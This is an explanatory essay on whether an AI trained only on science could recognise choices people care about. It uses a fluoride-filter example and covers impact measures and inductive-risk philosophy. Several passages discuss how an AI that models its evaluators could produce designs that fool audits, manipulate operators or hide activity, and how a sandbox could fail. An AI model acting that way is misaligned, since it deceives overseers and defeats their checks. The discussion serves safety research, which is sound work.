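# Can an AI that knows only science recognise the choices people would care about?

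## What is a value-laden decision point, and why keep the AI that must find it ignorant of people?

A value-laden decision point is a choice in technical work where the options differ in a way that people care about and the stated task doesn't settle. For example, an engineer who has to remove fluoride from well water is given a target concentration. She must still decide which material to filter with, how long a family waits for a bucket of water, and where the used material ends up, and the people who will drink the water may have strong views on all of these. Human engineers handle most such choices without much thought because they know the people they build for, or people like them. They know that people may well care what their water is filtered through, but not which screw thread holds the lid on.

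A choice is a value-laden decision point only if people would care about it and the task leaves it open. A choice between two numerical settings that lead to the same filter doesn't qualify, because nobody cares about the difference. A choice that matters a great deal doesn't qualify either if the task has already settled it. For example, if the client has written "no animal products" into the order, the engineer only has to comply. It is enough that some of the people affected would care, and they need not agree with one another.

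Detection is noticing that a choice is value-laden, and resolution is deciding it. An AI system could detect a choice without resolving it by deferring, which means stopping and passing the choice to a person. Deferral requires no view about the right answer. An AI ignorant of people looks workable only because it can leave resolution to them. A detector can still go wrong by staying silent about a choice people care about (a missed choice) or by asking about one they do not (a needless question). A system could easily avoid missed choices by asking about everything, or needless questions by never asking, but it is hard to keep both errors low at once.

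### STEM AI and Scientist AI

A science-only AI is one that developers train on science, engineering and mathematics and deliberately keep from learning about people. The simplest version is STEM AI, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in 2020. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from those fields. They would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a trained model, to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger had in mind a system that could work on protein folding or nanotechnology and would be far worse at tricking its operators than one with detailed models of human behaviour.

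He thought the best STEM AIs, at the limit of training, would likely have goals at odds with human ones, but he hoped that keeping them ignorant of people would make it easier to stop such goals from forming. He also noted that the sandbox could fail, because a model that considers only science might build other models that consider more. And a STEM AI could not help with alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because that work requires thinking about people.

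Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a system that explains the world from observations without acting in it. Although it sounds similar to an AI kept ignorant of people, it differs because even the 2025 proposal had it model human beings. Bengio and colleagues argued that a system can model an agent without being one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more formal account. Its central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor's training depends only on a fixed dataset and prior probabilities. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance.

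The design gives the Predictor knowledge of people but no goals. The Predictor learns from ordinary human writing, after a processing step that recasts most of it as "communication acts". This step records "Red is the best color" as the fact that a particular person said so, and it treats "torture is wrong" the same way. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to forecast planning and deception in others without having a stake in the outcome. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, the Predictor can predict whether an action is likely to violate a moral principle but does not care about the principle.

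One of LawZero's examples shows where values come in. A user asks whether a procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the surrounding software estimates how likely an outcome on a list of harms is if it releases the figure and if it releases nothing. If the first probability exceeds the second by more than a threshold, the software withholds the answer. In the example the estimated chance of harm is 30%, which is much too high for a toxin. The system's designers supply the list of harms, and the software has no step for adding to it.

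A Scientist AI could therefore take the statement "some households here would object to water that has passed through cow bone" and return a probability. Somebody would still have to think of the statement, or write code that generates such statements. But the answer would rest openly on a human model, which here means any part of a system that predicts what people want, approve of or do. A system in the mould of STEM AI has no such resource, and it is for that kind of system that detection becomes a puzzle. (Scientist AI is also still a design on paper in important respects. Bengio and colleagues specify the step that recasts human text only as a set of requirements, with no finished algorithm.)

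### Reasons for leaving human models out

If knowledge of people helps an AI notice what they care about, withholding it needs a good reason. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several. It distinguishes what people want on reflection from procedures that estimate it, such as a yes or no from an evaluator with limited time. A human model captures the procedure, and a system that optimises against the procedure can drift away from what people want on reflection.

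Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its mass transit system. Engineers test the AI on invented city data, then on more outlandish data, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. In Kumar and Garrabrant's view, whether the city should go ahead depends a good deal on whether the AI contains a human model, because the evaluators can check only how a design looks to them. If the AI knows about transit but not about evaluators, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also has a model of what evaluators approve of, the design may look good partly because of that model. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, whose score becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject as it rises.

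The effect could be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30 of every 100 designs are good and the evaluators pass all of them. If the AI is ignorant of the evaluators and they pass one in ten of its bad designs, then 7 of the 70 bad designs pass, and a design that passes has a 30/37 chance of being good, about 81%. If the AI has a model of the evaluators and they pass nine in ten of its bad designs, then 63 bad designs pass and the chance falls to 30/93, about 32%. It falls even though the evaluators are as careful as before, because their judgement is no longer independent of the process that produced the designs.

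Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models does not remove the pressure towards designs that fool evaluators. If evaluators reject flawed designs and engineers rework the AI until its designs pass, this process selects for such designs even when the AI has no information about the evaluators. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the pressure to be weaker, because it acts only between rounds of debugging, whereas with a human model it acts during the system's own optimisation.

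The audit argument has a further limit that they do not discuss. It applies where evaluators have only their judgement to rely on, but in engineering they often have instruments. An electrode that measures fluoride gives the same reading however persuasive the designer was. So the argument seems weakest for filter performance and strongest for properties that no instrument measures, which unfortunately include much of what makes a choice value-laden.

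The next concern is manipulation. An AI with a good psychological model can predict what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook, which makes it much easier to hide activity from its operators or persuade them. Kumar and Garrabrant judge that only a small change in design would turn a system that models humans accurately into one that uses those models to manipulate them, but they don't measure how small. Manipulation is also only part of the danger. Software flaws are technical facts, so a science-only AI might find and exploit one without knowing anything about who wrote the code.

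The argument from bugs supposes that builders have a sound theory of safe AI but make a mistake in implementing it. The system's behaviour will then depend on its knowledge in a way nobody intended. Kumar and Garrabrant use the toy case of a flipped sign, where the system minimises what it should maximise. A puzzle solver with this bug fails at puzzles, but a system built to satisfy human preferences would use everything it had learned about those preferences to frustrate them. The worst outcomes depend on information about what people value, so a system without that information is less likely to produce them. Other parties could also gain leverage over a system that cares about human values by threatening those values.

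This argument seems right, but only about extreme cases. It gives no reason to expect fewer ordinary accidents, and an ignorant system may well cause more of them. An AI that designs filters without knowing that people drink from the neighbouring well could contaminate that well even if its code had no bugs.

Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative concerns. A detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed beings might come to contain goal-directed parts, though they think the increase in this second risk is small. They do not present the whole case as decisive, but they recommend that developers decide early and definitely whether modelling humans is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all.

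That advice is awkward for anyone who wants a detector between full knowledge of people and none. A system that finds value-laden choices by roughly guessing what people mind has a human model, though a poor one. It loses some of the independence that justified keeping it ignorant of people, and gains little accuracy. It therefore matters whether a proposed detection method is value-agnostic, meaning that the system applies it without any input about what people value, including input that nobody noticed.

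### The difficulty this creates

Kumar and Garrabrant are frank that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use. Someone has to turn a useful task into a well-specified task that makes no reference to people, and that someone must be either a human being or another system with no human model. Explicit specifications are fragile, and they usually leave out things people care about. (Complete ignorance is probably out of reach in any case, since even abstract tasks carry some trace of the people who set them.)

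Anything a specification leaves out may later become a value-laden decision point. A human engineer fills such gaps using her knowledge of people. A science-only AI lacks that knowledge, so it should ask. But every specification also leaves open many choices that nobody cares about, and the AI must work out which ones to ask about without knowing what matters to people.

An AI that knows nothing about people might still find value-laden decision points, although one general argument holds that this is impossible. A smoke alarm responds to something people care about without containing a model of people. Similarly, some technical quantity, such as the system's own uncertainty or the size of an effect, could indicate which choices people care about. The comparison also suggests a reason for doubt, because the alarm's designers knew what they were afraid of and chose what to measure accordingly.

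### A worked example: the fluoride filter

A hypothetical case lets us compare detection methods on the same choices. A village draws its drinking water from wells with too much fluoride. The villagers give a science-only AI one instruction: design a household filter that brings the fluoride in this water below 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The AI faces six choices while designing it.

**Constructed example: six choices in the design of a fluoride filter. The options and confidence figures are invented.**

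| Choice | What the AI predicts | Confidence | Value-laden? | What people may care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser or tighter error tolerance in the flow simulation | Both settings lead to the same filter | 99% | No | Nothing |
| One of two harmless housings | Which one flows slightly better | 55% | No | Nothing; no household would notice the difference |
| Bone char or activated alumina as the filter medium | Both cost the same and perform equally well | 99% | Yes | Whether water may pass through animal bone |
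| 1.0 mg/L of fluoride left at 5 litres an hour, or 1.4 mg/L at 10 | The fluoride level and flow rate of each version | 98% | Yes | Teeth and bones against time spent waiting |
| Declare the filter free of leaching now, or test further | The filter leaches nothing harmful | 80% | Yes | How bad a false assurance would be |
| Bury the spent medium near wells, or cart it away at 5% more cost | How much fluoride seeps from the buried medium | 95% | Yes | Who bears the risk and who pays |

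A perfect detector would flag four questions for the village to answer, none of them about the tolerance or the housing. The confidence figures describe only the technical predictions, not how likely it is that somebody cares.

The example's choice of medium also arises in real water treatment. Bone char is crushed animal bone that has been heated to drive off the organic matter, leaving a porous mineral that takes up fluoride. Activated alumina is a porous form of aluminium oxide. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for Drinking-water Quality* lists both among the methods for small supplies. The Groundwater Project, a publisher of books on groundwater, gives capacities of about 1,000 grams of fluoride per cubic metre for bone char and 1,200 for activated alumina, and rates the cost of bone char as low and that of alumina as medium. The example ignores these differences so that there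 is no technical reason to prefer either option.

Brunson and Sabatini (2009), in *Sustainable use and implementation of bone char*, note that filtering water through certain bones, such as those of cows or pigs, can offend religious and cultural beliefs and so may not be suitable. They state this as background to their experiments and offer no survey. The Groundwater Project likewise describes bone char as "not universally accepted". These sources support the claim that some users object, which is all the example needs, but neither gives a figure. The objection was one of two reasons Brunson and Sabatini gave for studying specific kinds of bone, and they went on to test char from fish. The other reason was that bones of different species vary in chemical composition. A science-only AI could have arrived at the chemical reason but would have had no access to the religious one.

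The choice between 1.0 and 1.4 mg/L is harder, because both versions satisfy the instruction. The limit of 1.5 mg/L is WHO's guideline value, which dates from 1984 and is based on evidence that higher concentrations increase the risk of dental fluorosis (changes in the tooth enamel) and, at much higher levels, of damage to the skeleton. The 2026 edition of WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* does not list fluoride among its key updates. Below the limit, benefits and harms overlap. Protection against tooth decay begins at about 0.5 mg/L and increases up to about 2 mg/L, according to WHO, while mild dental fluorosis may affect 12–33% of people at 0.9–1.2 mg/L.

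Fluoride intake also depends on how much people drink. Someone who drinks 2 litres a day takes in 2.0 mg of fluoride with the slower filter and 2.8 mg with the faster one. At 4 litres a day, which is plausible for heavy work in a hot place, the figures are 4.0 and 5.6 mg. Even without fluoride from tea and food, 5.6 mg is close to the 6 mg a day at which WHO advises authorities to consider a stricter local limit. The review *Global groundwater contamination by geogenic fluoride* cites an Iranian study that calculated the best concentration for each province. The values ranged from 0.64 to 1.04 mg/L, with warm provinces near the bottom. By that standard, the faster filter's 1.4 mg/L is too high. However, a household that needs 20 litres waits two hours with the faster filter and four with the slower one. The AI can calculate all of this with little error, but still have no way to weigh marked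 teeth against two more hours of waiting.

This choice also raises the question of how much knowledge "ignorant of people" excludes. A system can represent the biochemistry of fluoride building up in enamel and bone without predicting what anyone wants, but knowing that a teenager minds a visible mark on her teeth is part of a human model. The definition used here allows the biochemistry. A stricter builder might exclude human biology altogether, and that system would represent 1.0 and 1.4 only as two numbers below a limit.

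In the leaching case, the AI is 80% confident that the filter releases nothing harmful into the water. Even if this figure is well calibrated, so that claims the AI makes at 80% confidence turn out true four times in five, it does not settle whether 80% is enough to tell the village that the filter is safe. That depends on how badly a false assurance would hurt the people who drink the water, and on how many families would go on drinking untreated water during further tests.

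Disposing of the spent medium raises a question about who bears the risk. The medium holds the fluoride that the filter took out of the water, and burying it near the wells saves buyers 5%. Any fluoride that seeps back reaches whoever uses the nearest well, possibly a household that never bought a filter. The instruction mentions neither cost nor neighbours, and predicting the seepage, even with 95% confidence, does not settle whose interests should count for more.

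## Is there a general argument that it cannot be done?

There is a short argument that no system can reliably find the choices people would care about from technical facts alone. Two communities can share all the technical facts and differ in what they value. A detector whose only input is technical facts will give the same answer for both, so if one community cares about a choice and the other doesn't, the detector must be wrong about one of them.

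### Two villages with the same water

Suppose the science-only AI designs its fluoride filter for two villages. Both have the same wells, the same prices and the same supplies of bone char and activated alumina. In the upper village, several families refuse to drink water that has passed through animal bone. In the lower village nobody minds. The choice of medium is therefore a value-laden decision point in the upper village and an ordinary technical choice in the lower one. The argument then runs as follows:

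1. The detector is value-agnostic, so its answer depends only on the technical description of the choice: what the two media contain, how much fluoride they take up and what they cost.
2. That description is the same in both villages, so the detector flags the medium in both or in neither.
3. If it flags the medium, it puts a needless question to the lower village. If it stays silent, it misses a choice in the upper village.
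4. A builder who will accept no missed choices must therefore have it flag the medium everywhere. The same goes for every other choice that some community would care about.
5. A builder who knows nothing about people can't rule out any values in advance. For any two options that differ, some possible set of values puts one above the other. So the detector must flag every choice whose options differ at all.

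The detector's output D(x) depends only on the technical description x, while the correct answer T(x, v) also depends on the community's values v. If T(x, v₁) and T(x, v₂) differ for two communities with values v₁ and v₂, D(x) can match only one of the two answers.

Steps 1 to 3 need only the definitions and one real disagreement, which the documented objections to bone char provide. Step 5 needs much more. In the filter example, it adds the two choices that the AI should have made without asking. A village that believed drinking water must never turn to the left would care which housing the AI picked. A village that objected to wasteful computation would care about the error tolerance, even though both settings lead to the same filter. These villages are absurd, but a system that knows nothing about people has no grounds to say so.

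Flagging at random doesn't help either. Suppose a share p of villages objects to bone char and the detector flags the medium with probability q. It then misses the choice in p(1 − q) of villages and flags it needlessly in (1 − p)q of them. If one village in five objects, a detector that never flags the medium is wrong in 20% of villages, one that always flags it is wrong in 80%, and one that tosses a coin is wrong in 50%. The combined error can't fall below the smaller of p and 1 − p. To choose the best q, the builder needs to know two facts about people, namely p and how much worse a missed choice is than a needless flag.

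### The bucket of water

An older thought experiment makes the same point about a robot that acts. Some researchers had hoped that an AI could act safely by avoiding changes that are hard to reverse, which seems to require no knowledge of people. In *Reversible changes* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong tests this idea by imagining a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool.

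How much harm the kick does, and whether the robot can reverse it, depend on what people care about. Armstrong gives three examples. If the bucket held ordinary water, people care only about having roughly that much, and the robot can refill it from the pool. If somebody had carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring that exact balance takes a lot of work. If the water was from the last bath of a husband who has since died, the particular molecules matter, and they can't be recovered.

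Two readers of the post, Donald Hobson and Michael Cohen, thought that a robot could use technical facts to recognise more of the losses people care about than Armstrong allowed. Hobson imagined that the water was going into a nuclear reactor that would explode if the salts were wrong. The robot can predict an explosion without consulting anybody's preferences. Cohen suggested that losing an expensive mixture would set back most goals that the mixture was useful for, and losing a cheap one would not, so the robot could distinguish the two with a measure based on many goals.

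Both replies seem right about the industrial bucket, but neither helps with the bathwater. No reactor depends on it, and tap water would serve every practical purpose as well. The widow minds because of where the water has been. Bone char is similar, because the families object to where it came from. So the argument is stronger when people value a thing for its history or meaning than when they value it for its uses.

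Armstrong thinks the robot cannot simply leave every bucket alone. Almost any action does irreversible harm according to some possible set of values, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be able to kick a bucket when there is a good reason to and nobody cares about the contents, and he argues that only human preferences determine when that is so.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, makes a broader claim about impact measures, which are formulas that score how much an action changes what can be reached or achieved afterwards. He thinks it is hard for such a measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (preventing every catastrophe) and useful (still letting the AI do worthwhile things) all at once. A measure that forbids all actions is objective and safe but not useful, while one that permits all actions is objective and useful but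 not safe.

Shah's example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People could have valued human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that permits AlphaGo while preventing catastrophes therefore seems to need some information about what people value. Shah said he believed this but had not proved it. Alexander Turner, who was developing an impact measure, cautioned that it is often hard to tell "this can't be done" from "I don't yet see how to do it".

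That caution applies less to the two villages, because the steps there form a proof. But the proof shows only that a value-agnostic detector must either miss some choices people care about or ask some needless questions. Shah believes something stronger, which would apply even to a measure that only had to catch catastrophes.

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who has designed impact measures, agrees with Shah. In 2021 she said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP that an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is probably not possible, although she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. She had written earlier, in a comment on Armstrong's post, that a measure with no access to human preferences could give the same penalty for kicking a more valuable bucket and a less valuable one. Her version of the difficulty didn't refer to molecules or reversibility.

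### What the argument leaves open

The proof rules out a value-agnostic detector that misses nothing and asks few questions, but leaves open one that catches most of what people care about. The five steps compare one choice across two villages. In ordinary use, a detector has to sort many choices within a single village, which it could do fairly well even if it treated every village alike.

Suppose, using invented figures, that designing a filter involves 1,000 small choices and a village cares about 40 of them. A detector that flagged 100 at random would catch 4 on average. If some technical property tends to be present in the choices people care about, a detector based on it might flag 100 and catch 30. It would still miss 10, ask 70 needless questions and be unable to tell the upper village from the lower one. But it would catch more than seven times as many as random flagging, and the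 argument doesn't show that such a detector is impossible. Whether any technical property is that informative is an empirical question, and to answer it somebody would have to compare the flags with what villagers say they care about. If the builder then adjusts the detector to fit their answers, the detector has received information about people.

A detector also has an easier job than Armstrong's robot, which never crosses the pool if it is overcautious. A robot with an overcautious detector can ask about the bucket and cross once someone answers. A detector might therefore be tolerable even with a rate of false alarms that would make an impact measure useless, at least until people get tired of answering.

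A builder who tries to avoid step 5 by having the detector rank choices by how much their options differ, and ask only about the top few, must choose a unit of difference. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example in which an AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, the death of every human is trivial by comparison. They conclude that a meaningful definition of impact depends on which changes people care about. The detector's ranking has the same problem on a smaller scale. Ranked by chemical composition, the choice between bone char and alumina comes near the top, because one is largely calcium phosphate and the other aluminium oxide. Ranked by cost or by fluoride removed, it comes last, because the options are equal, and chemistry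 gives no reason to prefer any of these rankings over the others.

The premise that the villages share all their technical facts may also fail for real communities, because those that differ in their values usually differ physically too. A village that avoids pork will probably have no pigs, which a camera could show. In the discussion of Armstrong's bucket, Krakovna noted that an AI can infer human preferences from the state in which it finds the world, without further input. A detector that did this might well tell the two villages apart, but it would be a human model, because it would be predicting what people want from what they have done. The premise holds for a system that gets no traces of what people have done, and a developer who wants an AI ignorant of people has to keep those traces out.

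### Narrowing the range of values

Step 5 produces so many questions because it allows for every possible set of values. Several replies try to shrink that set.

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2020) accepts that anything could be a catastrophe for somebody. Tying a shoelace would be one for an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. He replies that human values are not so delicate, because people can build something good after most losses as long as they have energy, resources, time and competence. He thinks most catastrophes for people would also damage the prospects of agents with very different goals. If so, an AI might recognise the worst outcomes without knowing whose goals were at stake.

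A theorem in Turner's earlier post *Towards a New Impact Measure* shows why some such narrowing is necessary. If every goal that a computer program could express is counted, then any action that changes how well an agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, also changes how well it could achieve at least one other goal. This is because an action that helps the agent makes some high-scoring course of events more likely, and that course of events always scores well on some other goal too. Turner welcomed this result because it meant that no clever plan could make progress without incurring the penalty in his measure. But it is discouraging for a detector, which would have a reason to flag every choice that affects the task, since each one also affects some other goal.

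Turner's reply seems to help most with the choice of where to bury the spent medium, because a contaminated well plausibly gets in the way of almost anything a household might want to do. It helps much less with bone char, because a family that discovers its water has been filtered through it still has its health, its money and its well, and is no worse placed to pursue most goals. Turner is concerned with catastrophes, and most value-laden decision points do not involve them.

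Some of his readers also doubted the claim about human values. Martín Soto commented on TurnTrout's post that people go on regretting events such as the Holocaust even while they work for a better future. Similarly, the family can't undo what it drank. There is also some dispute about the mathematics of goals that converge on the same resources. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad sets out five challenges to such theorems, including a theorem by Turner and colleagues.

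Krakovna instead gives up value-agnosticism, which she said on AXRP is not necessarily that important. Designers could build human preferences into how a measure represents the world or how it weights different outcomes. In a comment on Armstrong's post, she had proposed a more modest standard, that a measure should need less input about human preferences than learning human values in general. Armstrong replied that he fully agreed. In his view, low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact.

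Detecting that people care about a choice seems likely to require less information than working out what they prefer. Suppose the AI has five possible filter materials. Whether the village cares which one the AI uses is a yes-or-no question, but ranking the materials as the village would means picking out one of 120 possible orders, and may also require a way to settle disagreements between families. An impact measure needs an intermediate amount of information. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), such a measure has to separate good side effects from bad and neutral ones, which requires information that the size of the impact does not supply. A detector only has to separate the neutral ones from the rest, and people can then decide which are good. The difference is much smaller when there are only two options, because an AI that knows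 the village cares only has to learn which of the two it prefers.

It is less clear how much preference information would be enough. Krakovna said she was not very certain that building preferences into an impact measure is easier than learning human values outright. She saw an advantage in keeping the low-impact part of a system separate from the rest of its goal, because people could then interpret the system more easily.

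Two recent papers give reasons for caution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an agent that controls two railway switches, which can leave two trains in four possible states. People value these states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for a crash. The agent's values match theirs on the first three, but it values the crash at 1.0 and so prefers it to the others. An agent can therefore be right about most outcomes and still choose the worst one. Similarly, a filter detector that is right about five choices out of six has done badly if, on the sixth, it wrongly reports that nothing harmful leaches into the water.

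Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that under certain conditions a designer would have to send a prohibitively long message to give a very capable agent a safe goal. In their model, the agent builds a fixed goal from the designer's message about what she wants, then pursues it. The message must be at least as long, in bits, as the mutual information between her true preferences and the agent's goal (how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other). Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, because the danger comes from an agent competent enough to find the outcomes that its goal gets wrong.

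Neither result applies directly to a detector. The railway agent and the agent in Marklund and colleagues' model both search for whatever scores highest, so they tend to choose options that score well because of errors in their information. A detector that only raises questions has no such tendency, and an error in its information leads to a missed choice or a needless question. But if developers rewarded the AI for designs that raised few flags, this would push it towards designs with problems the detector couldn't pick up, and a small gap in the preference information could do much more damage.

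The simplest way to narrow the range is to consider only the values people actually hold, which are a small part of the possible ones. Presumably no village has a rule against its water turning left, but many people have rules about what they will take from animals. A detector that had to allow only for actual human values could flag the medium and pass over the housing. It wouldn't need to know which village it was working for, because it could ask some needless questions in the lower village and still ask far fewer than step 5 requires.

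However, the AI would need to know where human values fall within the range of possible values, and that knowledge is itself a human model. Even the statement that some people object to drinking what has touched certain animals is a prediction about what people disapprove of. The builder could rewrite it as a technical rule, such as "flag any material of animal origin that comes into contact with the water". Like the smoke alarm, the rule would contain no model of people, but it still wouldn't be value-agnostic, because the builder used her knowledge of people to write it.

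A list of materials seems far less dangerous than the human models that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, since an AI could hardly learn to deceive an evaluator from it. But such a rule covers only the cases its builder foresaw. Suppose the next village can dig its well either beside a graveyard or in an open field, and the water is equally clean in both places. Someone who understood why the families refuse bone char might guess that they would want a say in this too. The AI's rule about animals would not help it here, because neither site involves animals.

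## Have human scientists managed to hand their value judgements to others?

Human scientists have long tried to do what developers would want from a science-only AI, which is to supply technical findings and leave the value judgements to others. Scientists know far more than such an AI would about what people care about, so if they have struggled, the AI is unlikely to do better.

*How uncertainty interacts with ethical values in climate change research*, by Helgeson, Parker and Tuana, describes a common view that science should set out the probable consequences of each policy, and ethical judgements should determine which consequences are most desirable. Philosophers of science have argued for some seventy years over whether scientists can do their part without making value judgements themselves.

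### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim, and how serious it is depends on whom the error harms. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner used this idea to argue that scientists make value judgements simply by doing science:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
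3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. A judgement about how bad that would be is a value judgement, and typically an ethical one. So scientists make value judgements as scientists.

Rudner compared a drug with a batch of belt buckles. We would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped buckles is sound. Parker makes the same point in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, using a new medical procedure for children and a batch of shampoo bottles.

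Decision theory makes step 4 exact. Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis leads to a loss of A, wrongly rejecting it leads to a loss of R, and being right leads to no loss. Accepting it has the lower expected loss when its probability is above A/(A + R). If a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, as it might be for the drug, the probability has to be above 99%. If it is three times as bad, the probability only has to be above 75%. The scientist can estimate the probability from evidence, but A and R depend on what people stand to lose and how much they mind losing it.

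Rudner argued against the ideal of value-free science. Its defenders allow ethical and social values to influence which questions scientists study and how they treat their research subjects, but not how they judge whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. Betz (2013, *In defence of the value free ideal*) derives the ideal from democracy and personal autonomy, arguing that if experts' moral views influence the findings everyone relies on, a few experts end up setting collective goals.

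Betz also finds a gap in Rudner's argument. A scientist whose evidence doesn't settle a question could simply roll a die, and it is not obvious which values she would be relying on. He thinks Heather Douglas, who revived the argument from 2000 onwards, has a stronger version. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. The scientists have to set a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and choose between a model with a safe dose and one in which risk rises in proportion to the dose. Regulators will shut down useful industries if the scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, and the public will stay exposed if they make the opposite mistake. Douglas argues that anyone whose choice could do such harm has a duty to consider it, so rolling a die would be irresponsible.

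Her version is more relevant to a science-only AI. An AI that settled the leaching question at random wouldn't express anyone's values, but the villagers would still have to drink the filtered water.

### Reporting a probability and accepting nothing

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 by denying step 1. In his view, as Parker summarises it, a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Decision makers with their own ethical and political commitments then judge whether a probability is high enough to act on.

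This seems to suit the leaching choice well. The AI reports an 80% probability that the filter leaches nothing harmful, and the village decides whether to call it safe. By the formula above, 80% is enough if a false assurance is less than four times as bad as a needless delay. The village supplies that ratio, and the AI needs no human model to supply the 80%. (Scientist AI, which also reports probabilities, divides the work in much the same way.)

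Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, which could also be wrong. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes the result as a regress. The claim that a hypothesis has probability p has only some probability p′ of being correct, p′ is uncertain in turn, and so on. Brown grants that the practical stakes may shrink at each step, but they never reach zero.

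A single step of the regress can change what the village does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI could use either of two reasonable methods to estimate the leaching, and that one gives an 80% chance that the filter is safe and the other gives 72%. A village that considers a false assurance three times as bad as a delay needs more than 75%, so it would call the filter safe under the first method and order more tests under the second. A village that considers it nine times as bad needs more than 90%, and would order more tests either way. So the AI can't tell whether the choice of method matters to the village it is working for unless it knows how that village weighs the two errors.

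Parker notes that at least two philosophers doubt whether Rudner's rejoinder answers Jeffrey. Sandra Mitchell thinks it confuses believing something with acting on it. Eric Winsberg points out that, for Jeffrey, worries about further layers of uncertainty don't arise, because people always have precise degrees of belief, which their bets reveal. These doubts seem fair about what a scientist believes, but they apply less to a published figure, because the village acts on the figure it receives, and somebody had to pick the method that produced it.

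### Betz's defence by hedging

The AI could report both 80% and 72%, which is roughly what Betz recommends. He accepts that Rudner's argument would be very strong if scientists had to give plain answers such as "dioxins are carcinogenic". But he thinks they can hedge instead, by giving a range, running several models, or varying the significance level and showing how the result changes. They can also report only that an outcome is possible given current knowledge, or make a finding conditional on an assumption the reader can reject.

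If a claim is still uncertain after all this, Betz would have scientists weaken it further, until it is as well confirmed as the claim that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. Officials rely on such facts without weighing the chance that they are false, so no inductive risk worth managing remains. In his view, the critics are plainly wrong to assume that every hedged claim has a substantial chance of error, because a statement that fully sets out what scientists don't know is itself well supported.

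Betz's example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the scientists writing its fifth assessment report. The guidance distinguishes six states of understanding. In the lowest, scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it, and Betz advises them to report just that. In the higher states they can give, in ascending order, the direction of a change, its order of magnitude, a range, a probability and a full probability distribution. As Betz reads the guidance, scientists who can't agree on a probability should give a range instead. He does not claim that the IPCC's reports always follow the guidance.

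The main drawback of hedging is that it makes findings less informative. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that hedging can violate a principle against passing the buck, under which scientists ought to offer their judgement when it would help people decide. Brown adds that scientists have to trade certainty against usefulness, and that how much of one to give up for the other is a value judgement. For example, the AI could report that the filter possibly leaches something harmful. That would almost certainly be true whether it had run two tests or two thousand, but it would barely help the village decide. Betz acknowledges that value-free advice might do social harm in some settings, though he says that critics have not supported this with detailed evidence.

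Betz also sets aside a separate argument, that some scientific concepts already contain value judgements, but it matters in the leaching case. The AI's 80% is the probability that nothing *harmful* leaches out, so it depends on a list of substances and concentrations that somebody has judged harmful. If the list leaves out a metal that makes water taste bitter without making anyone ill, even careful hedging by the AI won't reveal the omission, because the uncertainty it reports covers only the items on the list.

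### Mapping the options for somebody else to choose

Hedging is an attempt to keep values out of the findings. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) say this can't be done because they think facts and values are always entangled, but they still want to leave the choice to policymakers. In their "pragmatic-enlightened model", researchers act as mapmakers. They explore several policy pathways with the people affected and set out the practical consequences of each, including side effects and trade-offs. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that the IPCC's Working Group III, on limiting climate change, uses this model to some extent.

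They reject the simpler arrangement in which politicians set a goal and researchers look for the best way to reach it. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people often can't judge a goal until they have seen what reaching it involves. They therefore think researchers should analyse the problem, propose means, trace the consequences, and then let people reconsider the goal as well as the means.

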